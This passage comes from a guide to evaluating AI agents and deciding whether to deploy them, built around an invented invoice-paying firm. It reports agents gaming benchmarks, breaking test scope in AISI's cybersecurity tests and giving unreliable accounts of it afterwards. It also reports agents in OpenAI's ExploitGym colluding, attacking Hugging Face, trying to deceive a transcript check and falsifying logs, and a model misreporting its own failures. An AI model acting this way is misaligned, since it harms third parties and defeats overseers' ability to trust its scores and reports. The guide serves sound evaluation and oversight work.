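But faulty tasks, like uneven verifier errors, can reverse the ranking of systems if they help some more than others. Suppose 38% of tasks are impossible, as on τ-bench's airline set, and an agent passes those by changing nothing. Agent A solves 50% of the possible tasks and changes nothing on 60% of the impossible ones. Agent B solves 30% of the possible tasks but gives up so readily that it passes all the impossible ones. A scores 54% and B scores 57%, so the benchmark ranks the less capable agent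 first.

Rankings are also less reliable when scores are close. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger tests changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. A flawed benchmark is therefore most trustworthy for comparing similar kinds of agent whose scores are far apart.

Even a correct ranking is weak evidence that a benchmark measures the intended ability. Stronger models tend to be better at many things, so a test of general knowledge might rank invoice agents correctly even if it contained no invoices. A stricter check is whether the benchmark's scores predict results on real invoices better than a general test does.

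A ranking also can't show whether the best agent is reliable enough to pay suppliers unattended.

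## Checking that a score was earned: cheating, leaked answers, test awareness and faulty scoring code

Before relying on a score, an evaluator has to check that the agent earned it by doing the task. Suppose the invented invoice firm tests its agent on last year's invoices and gives it a copy of the whole ledger, including later entries that show what the clerk paid on each invoice. An agent that looks up those entries can pass without deciding anything itself. It hasn't broken a rule, because searching the ledger is part of the job, but its score is weak evidence of how it will handle an invoice that nobody has paid yet.

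### From a reachable shortcut to an inflated score

In their July 2026 audit of agent benchmarks, Shao and colleagues split such cases into three steps: the test leaves a shortcut within the agent's reach, the agent uses it, and the verifier gives credit for the result. If the invoice agent opens the later entries but they don't affect what it pays, its score is still valid. The exception is a verifier that gives credit when no work has been done, such as for an empty file, which makes the score misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

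Where a comparison exists, the audit measures the damage as a gap:

G = exploited score − intended score

The exploited score is what the agent got by using the shortcut, and the intended score is what it gets on the same task without it. In one constructed case, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so G was 0.621. Almost all of the score came from the order of the list, but the submitted code would have looked ordinary to a reviewer.

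The audit reports four other gaps, ranging from 0.447 to 1.00 (an empty submission that got full marks). These come from individual cases where a comparison happened to be available, so they don't show how inflated scores are on average.

### What the audit found in 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues then looked for all three links in 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. Software picked out suspicious events, and a model judge, GPT-5.5, had to cite the exact log entry or file behind each link. It found misleading credit in 331 of 494 runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and in 24 of 36 (66.7%) on AutoLab. No other set of runs exceeded 21.7%, and five had no cases.

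The 494 Frontier Science runs are only the ones that passed out of 960 attempts. About a third of all attempts therefore earned a misleading pass. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so the rates for those benchmarks don't apply to all their runs. Four of the five clean sets came from internal test suites at Tencent, where some of the researchers work, and outsiders can't easily check them.

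The judge also makes mistakes. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 that copied a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest ones. The paper reports a precision of 0.94, meaning 94% of the judge's flags were right, but that figure is high partly because most of these runs had copied. With the same error rates on a benchmark where 5% of runs cheat, only about one flag in five would be right. The judge did better on a second benchmark, where it matched all 21 human labels. On Frontier Science, the misses probably outweigh the false alarms, and correcting for both would raise the 67% to about 84%, though 12 honest runs are too few to make that estimate reliable.

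### Cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests

Some shortcuts break the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Since hacking is the task, each test defines which systems the model may attack, and AISI counts anything outside that scope as cheating.

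A model monitor read every trajectory and labelled whole runs and single actions. AISI staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating they had found by hand. The resulting counts are minimums.

Every model tested by Britain's safety institute (AISI), from GPT-5.4 to Claude Mythos Preview, tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the GPT models mostly attacked other systems or searched the web, while the Claude models tended to get around the limits of the test environment. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. AISI infers that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

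Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to identify cheating. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence, because it often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes before each action, rarely wrote any before the action that counted as cheating. In other runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

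AISI also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results. It knows of no cheating that has inflated those results, but it can't rule out cheating that both the monitor and the reviewers missed.

### Three scores for one model

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this decision with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

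METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
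| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting these runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks without cheating, which nobody knows. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust, so it relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

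### The Hugging Face incident

AISI's most striking case of cheating came from a task that AISI had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Impossible tasks had much worse consequences at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use one specified software vulnerability to retrieve a flag. It started tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets,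 and got into parts of its production systems.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is exploitable. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but the pattern fits METR's conclusion that agents with hopeless tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends a reference solution for every task, which would have shown which tasks were known to be solvable.

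Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. As far as METR could tell, submitting those flags would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive this transcript check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

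METR believes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. On either account, the evaluation had failed before the attack began, because its scorer would have passed agents that hadn't done the task. A stricter scorer would have protected the score but might not have prevented the attack, because the agents were already acting as if the scorer were stricter.

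The outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. To check how complete these were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, so the scale of the incident and the order of events are fairly well established.

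Other conclusions are weaker. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It missed a large amount of data at one point and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some actions. The known falsifications were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

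The investigators also don't know whether the agents would eventually have fooled the scorer, because many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July for unexplained reasons. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, though OpenAI reports that training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

### Answers found and answers remembered

OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees is much less dramatic and consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar cases from other evaluators. Cybersecurity agents found the flags for their tests in blog posts, and web agents opened the benchmark's dataset online.

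On Frontier Science, agents mostly found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. Whether this invalidates the score depends on what the score is used to claim. A company that wants an agent to find published results might be happy with this behavior, but the score doesn't show that the agent can work out such results itself.

The usual test is to run the same tasks without access to the source. The audit reports a gap of 0.447 for Frontier Science as the effect of removing the answers. That number also equals the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). If the gap was calculated this way, some of it could reflect other differences between the runs. For example, easier questions may have papers that are easier to find.

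Cutting off web access doesn't prevent contamination like that in SWE-bench Verified, because a model can still answer from memory, which leaves no trace in the log as a search would. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. It wrote out the best known design, which is public, with no sign of a search and got full marks. The audit counted that run as misleading, but it excluded three labelled Frontier Science runs in which the model had answered from memory without using any tools. Its 67% figure therefore mainly measures copying during the run.

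Evaluators can reduce contamination by writing new tasks or changing the details of old ones. The invented firm's agent has probably never seen last year's invoices, because they are private, but the ledger still contains the clerk's answers. The firm could cut off each copy of the ledger at the date the invoice arrived, which removes the clerk's answer and leaves everything the clerk knew at the time.

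### When the model recognises the test

A score can also mislead if the agent behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. This suspicion is called test awareness or evaluation awareness. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that a wide range of models show it, often stating that they are in an evaluation and speculating about its purpose.

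The simplest way to measure test awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an earlier Mythos model showed signs of awareness that did not appear in its written reasoning. Evaluators can also ask a model directly to tell tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily four models drew this distinction unprompted and how well they could draw it. A third method is to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

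Results from that third method conflict. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. This result is the worrying one because it means tests make a model look safer than it is.

Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite gap at OpenAI, where all six models they studied handled safety decisions worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did make one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

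Eight days later, peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that a single line about testing cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative. They may still be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the line mentioned that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, which hints at what was being tested.

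Recognising a test therefore needn't change what a model does. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in an evaluation and cheated anyway. But an evaluator learns less from a test if they can't tell whether the model's suspicion affected its behaviour. If a model behaves well in all 100 runs and never suspects a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3% of similar runs. If it suspects a test in 96 of those runs, and might have behaved well for that reason, the evaluator can rely only on the other four. At the same confidence level, those four runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as 53%.

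That is the worst case. A model that suspects a test just as often in real use might behave the same way in both, so the evaluator also needs to know how often the model voices suspicion outside tests. Other differences between tests and real use can matter as much. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

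### Scoring code that fails silently

Sometimes the agent behaves normally but the scoring software makes an error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated published results on two respected leaderboards, τ²-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), without running any agents. The first three errors in the table were on HAL and the last was on τ²-bench.

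| What readers thought they saw | What the software had done | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose agent's accuracy on airline tasks | Stored conversations it never graded as failures | 30% instead of 43% |
| The cost of a run | Counted some calls to the model twice | Exactly double in 70 of 134 runs |
| The agent's actions | Mixed in the grader's own actions | 68% of 2,334 records |
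| Old runs rescored with newer code | Applied changed criteria, or left out tools the run had used | From 7 points too low to 2.5 too high in one set, and 59 to 82 points too low in another |

The first error made an agent built for the benchmark look 13 points better than the general-purpose agent. The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often signed off in a way that didn't count as an ending. As a result, HAL graded only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised agent. When Liu graded every conversation under the same rule, the two agents tied.

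Most of that gain came from tasks where the correct result is an unchanged database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the general-purpose agent's score still rose from 28% to 33%. It had made the required change in each of the 23 extra passes, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

Because of the third error, 58 records in the log showed the complete reference solution even though the agent had taken no action. Anyone reading the log would have credited the agent with the grader's work.

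The changed criteria in the last row were a legitimate revision of the tasks, but the missing tools were a bug. Even a correct and announced fix can change the rankings on a leaderboard. A fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of their errors within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but by early November they had not corrected the numbers. τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied by then. Liu suggests that leaderboards publish the share of runs they graded, which would have exposed the 51% immediately. Liu also suggests that they count each model call once, label who took each recorded action, and state which version of the scoring code produced each result.

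These are unlikely to be isolated cases. *Position* (2026) describes an evaluation harness that recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between two programs. Audits can fail in the same way. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found that, on two benchmarks, its edits to test questions had never reached the prompt the scorer used, although a check against an older version of the prompt suggested that nearly all of them had.

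### Reading the logs

None of these problems shows up in the score, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators must also read the logs. They tried this on 13 agents' runs of τ-bench's airline tasks, starting with tasks that hardly any agent passed and those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Model judges then decided whether each failure was deserved, and people checked the results. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing those tasks raised the average share that an agent passed all five times from 20.8% to 40.0%.

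The paper describes this as ability that the benchmark had hidden. The two averages imply that agents passed the faulty tasks consistently less than 2% of the time, so removing them was bound to roughly double the score. This doesn't mean the agents would have passed 40% of the faulty tasks if they had been repaired.

The logs also showed risks that weren't visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly, but customers who pushed for an exception to company policy were about four times as likely to get one from GPT-4 Turbo.

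Some critics would rather put the effort into better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut. Others say that if the agent succeeds, its method doesn't matter, but a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. The strongest objection is that long logs need model judges, which bring back all the problems of verifiers. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting one behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. That seems right for a narrow question, such as whether the agent opened a certain file. But the Hugging Face investigation, where the questions were broad and the logs enormous, shows how far wrong a model judge can still go.

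A workable routine combines their advice with the checks above:

1. Decide what the review is for. Looking for one dangerous act calls for a search that misses as little as possible, whereas estimating how often agents cheat requires knowing both error rates.
2. Count how many runs the verifier graded, and confirm that the logs are complete and distinguish the agent's actions from the grader's. *Transect* (2026), a tool for reading very long runs, can help to locate gaps in the record.
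3. Read the runs most likely to hide a problem, such as sudden jumps in score and tasks that every agent fails. Add a random sample of ordinary passes, since a good shortcut looks like one.
4. Write down what counts as a problem. If a model will do the labelling, measure its errors on fresh human-labelled runs, as for any other verifier.
5. Compare how often the problem occurs in passed and failed runs. Cheating that occurs only in failed runs hasn't inflated the score.

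The evaluator then has to decide what to do with the affected runs:

| What the logs show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The run is sound and fully recorded, but the scoring was wrong | Rescore it, along with every other agent's runs |
| The agent used a shortcut that the evaluator can close | Close it and rerun the task |
| The log or the environment was incomplete | Rerun the task |
| The task is impossible, or has no agreed answer | Drop it for every agent |

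*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of models trained on maths and code, used two of these remedies. After finding four defects in their code scorer, the researchers withheld the affected results and rescored the original models' saved answers with a repaired version. In their notes, they also call for dropping problems that the scorer can't run safely, which the software would otherwise have counted as failures.

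Suppose the invented firm's agent passes 170 of 200 test invoices, and the logs show that in 30 of those passes it looked up the clerk's later payment. Counting the 30 as passes gives 85%, counting them as failures gives 70%, and discarding them gives 82%. The firm can't tell from the existing runs which of these scores is most accurate. If it cuts off the ledger and reruns those 30 invoices, and the agent passes 20 of them, the score is 80%. Rerunning all 200 would be better, because the agent may have used the later entries in ways the reviewers didn't notice.

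## From a test score to a decision to deploy

A test score, even one obtained without cheating, measures a system's performance only on the tasks in the test. How well it predicts performance on new tasks, which is what matters for the decision to deploy, depends on how many tasks the test included, how varied they were and how closely they resemble the real work.

### What 200 tasks leave uncertain

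Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from all the tasks that could have been in it. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large that difference typically is. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, with a score of p on n tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent passes 70% of 200 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 64% to 76%. Halving its width would take 800 tasks.

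The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller recalculated results for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for this grouping. Suppose the invoice firm tests its agent on 200 invoices, ten from each of 20 suppliers, and the agent either always handles a supplier's layout correctly or never does. The firm then has only 20 independent tests. At a score of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points and the interval runs from 50% to 90%.

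Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the first example, the correct margin would be between 11 and 16 points instead of 6.

Agents also behave differently from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a statistics library for evaluations, two tests of the same model can give scores that differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it can't make up for having too few tasks. In an example of Miller's, where task difficulty is spread evenly, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number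 of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering a model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test.

A firm choosing between two agents can estimate the difference in their performance more precisely by comparing their results task by task. If both agents score around 70% on the same 200 tasks, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points. If the firm instead treated the scores as independent, it would calculate a standard error of 4.6 points. A seven-point lead would be statistically significant with the first standard error but not with the second.

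### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight independent tries, but it has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all eight. Researchers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries.

Pass@k suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, but it can make a weak system look strong. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Agents That Matter* that the success rate of AlphaCode, an early programming system, rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and to over 30% with a million. They also found that simple retrying strategies matched much more elaborate agents on a set of programming problems, even though one of those agents cost over 50 times as much to run. A firm buying an agent therefore needs to know how many tries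 the agent was given to reach its score and what they cost.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each task is run eight times, A will succeed all eight times on about 43% of tasks on average, and B on 90%. B is also easier to deploy if the firm can work out which invoices it fails on and send those to the clerk.

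*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by taking each task's success rate p and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Agent A scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1. This is one of twelve metrics the paper applies to 15 models on two benchmarks. Others measure whether an agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in a different order or the user rephrases the request, and whether its stated confidence predicts success. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only a little, much less than accuracy did.

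The metrics can't be entirely independent of accuracy, although they are meant to be. An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81 on the consistency formula, so consistency has to improve as accuracy approaches 100%. Rabanser and colleagues rightly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

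### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the invoice agent makes no mistakes on 300 test invoices. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, n independent tests with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

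At 10,000 payments a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 wrong payments. The agent's true failure rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it. Lowering the bound to ten wrong payments a month would take 3,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to one would take 30,000.

A single failure in the 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 160 payments a month. To get back to 1%, the firm needs to fix the fault and test the agent on 300 new invoices, because it has now adjusted the agent to pass the old ones. The bound also holds only if the verifier catches every failure. If the verifier passes 30% of wrong payments, as in the earlier example, the bound after 300 passes is about 1.4%.

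Independence is a strong assumption, and several ordinary situations break it:

- The firm runs the same 30 invoices ten times each. It has learned a lot about those 30 and little about any others.
- Invoices from one supplier succeed or fail together. With 30 suppliers the bound is about 10%, which would allow 1,000 wrong payments a month.
- The live invoices differ from the test set, for example because credit notes arrive only at the end of the year.
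- A fraudster discovers a trick that works and uses it again, so one failure makes the next more likely.

Related failures also tend to happen together. If a hundred wrong payments were spread over a month, the firm would have time to notice the first few, but a misread currency symbol could cause all hundred in one night.

### Whether benchmark success carries over to real work

Statistics cannot correct for a test that differs from the job. METR measured that difference directly for coding by studying whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches. The study covered 95 issues and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. To adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided every merge rate by 0.68, the share of human-written patches the maintainers accepted, so a model with a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below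 the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap.

The gap between test scores and merge rates is well established for these models and projects, but it isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, which would mean benchmarks were becoming more misleading. But when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The reasons for rejection also changed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them but being poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in how well the code was written.

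Results from a trial in real working conditions can differ from benchmark results. In METR's earlier study, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. The study tested people using AI tools, so it doesn't show how well an agent works alone, and the tools have improved a great deal since. But its design would suit the invoice firm, which could assign half its suppliers at random to the agent and half to the clerk for a month, then compare wrong payments, late payments and hours of work. It should assign whole suppliers rather than single invoices, because a duplicate payment involves two invoices from the same supplier.

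Epoch AI's test of models on its own work shows a similar gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, but that every task would still have been sent back for revision or rejected. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A manager who saw only the 65% might expect to finish the remaining third of the work by hand, but someone would first have to find mistakes like this one.

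The average also leaves out the models' clearest success, a simple chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will understate how much work is ready to hand over.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers the original brief, input files and finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects where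 the majority said yes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Evaluators marked 45.6% of the agents' submissions as poor quality, 35.7% as incomplete and 17.6% as having corrupted or unusable files, with some submissions in more than one category. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

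The rate has since risen quickly:

| When published | Agent's model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

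The mid-2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With 240 projects, the interval around 41.3% runs from about 35% to 47%, so chance can't explain the rise. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which could easily be due to chance.

The improvement came from better set-ups as well as better models. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Providing these resources is a fair way to find out what agents can do, but a firm with a simpler set-up shouldn't expect the same results.

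The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge tuned on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a convincing picture from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model. A judge can notice the substitution only by opening the 3D model.

An agent with an automation rate of 41.3% still fails most projects, so no client could safely accept its work without checking it. Checking may not take long. Evaluators in the original study took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, but they had a professional's version to compare it with, which a client wouldn't. The index also excludes work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. These exclusions matter for an agent like the invoice agent, which has to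 deal with suppliers' replies.

### Why a result for a model doesn't settle the safety of a system

The tests described so far measure whether an agent can do the work. Developers also test models for alignment, roughly whether they behave as people intend, and the results often serve as evidence that a product is safe. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined what eleven such benchmarks score. The set included Chatbot Arena, τ-bench, TruthfulQA (a test of factual accuracy) and, as a control, one benchmark for AI judges. Two outside coders rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties and agreed closely (kappa = 0.85).

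None of the eleven benchmarks measured whether a model's output helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or pointing out what is uncertain, and neither did five more coded later. Of the eleven, only τ-bench received partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model works. The audit shows what developers don't measure, but it doesn't show that their models do it badly. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the eight properties based on research on how people use computers, and they accept that other researchers might have chosen different ones.

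Their broader argument doesn't depend on that choice. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including its users and the people who oversee it. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. The first passes each question straight to the model, while the second uses software that makes the model ask about current medications and allergies first. A test of the model alone gives both clinics the same result, although the first clinic is much more likely to miss a dangerous combination.

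A firm can't assume that a safeguard will work equally well with every model. In one study, researchers tested three models in four set-ups and had coders rate 180 transcripts. A prompt asking for help with verification raised Claude Opus 4.7's average rating from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 in all four set-ups. The ratings measured the help that the models offered, and the researchers didn't test whether users then caught more mistakes.

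Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the usage data companies might cite as evaluation, such as completed tasks and returning customers, shows whether the company is meeting its goals, and a user who can't recognise a wrong answer may well return. In the invoice firm's case, a model that behaved well with read-only access to the ledger hasn't been tested with access to the bank.

### Deploying in stages

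Since no test beforehand can settle how the whole system will behave, the firm can let the agent do real work in stages, with little at risk in the early ones. It should write down the conditions for moving on before each stage begins. Otherwise, a manager who has already promised the savings will find it easy to explain away a bad month. For the invented agent, the plan might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
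|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Propose a payment for every live invoice while the clerk pays as before | At most 4 wrong proposals in 10,000, and none to a fraudster's account |
| Reversible actions | Queue payments overnight for release at noon, so the clerk can cancel them | Every trial cancellation works, and a month passes without a duplicate |
| Limited payments | Pay known suppliers at unchanged accounts, up to €500 each and €20,000 a night | At most 4 wrong payments in 10,000 |
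| The full claim | Pay invoices under €5,000, with approval for any new account | Return to an earlier stage if the limit is exceeded |

Shadow running lets the firm check far more of the agent's decisions than the clerk could review. Even if all of the clerk's hundred reviews a month were clean, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 3%. But while the clerk is still paying every invoice, software can compare all 10,000 of the clerk's decisions with the agent's proposals, and people can investigate the differences. They should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because the clerk and the agent could both miss the same duplicate invoice.

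The limit is four because the firm will tolerate ten mistakes a month. Four wrong proposals in 10,000 give a 95% upper bound of about nine a month, and five would push it above ten. A limit this strict will sometimes reject a good agent. An agent that averages four mistakes a month would fail the test 37% of the time, and one that averages two would fail about 5% of the time. The firm also has to fix the test's length in advance. If it extends a bad month and stops as soon as the results look good, the upper bound no longer has 95% confidence.

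The limit of ten wrong payments a month is a choice, and the clerk's record is a sensible starting point for setting it. If the clerk makes 20 wrong payments a month, rejecting an agent that makes ten because it isn't perfect would keep the worse system in place. The size of the mistakes matters too, since 20 small overpayments may cost less than one payment to a fraudster.

No money moves during shadow running, so the firm learns nothing about how the agent responds when the bank rejects a payment or a supplier complains. The firm can test some of this by queuing payments, while the clerk can still stop them. The delay is a safeguard only if someone, or a check that doesn't rely on the agent's records, examines the queue before noon.

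Spending limits cap the damage from failures that nobody predicted. The agent makes about 330 payments a night, so a limit of €500 per payment would still allow losses of about €165,000 by morning. The nightly limit of €20,000 is the one that protects the firm. The bank should enforce it, because a malfunctioning agent may not follow a limit written in its prompt. If the clerk reviews the account every morning, the firm can lose at most €20,000 before someone has a chance to notice, compared with €100,000 if the clerk reviews it every five nights.

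The agent should go back to shadow running whenever the firm changes the agent's model, prompt or tools. The clerk will no longer be paying every invoice by then, so to repeat the comparison, the firm needs to keep enough people who can do the work by hand.

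## Monitoring the system after release

Once the clerk stops paying every invoice, the invented firm has nothing to compare the agent's decisions with. It has to use the records the work leaves behind to find mistakes, preferably while it can still stop or reverse a payment.

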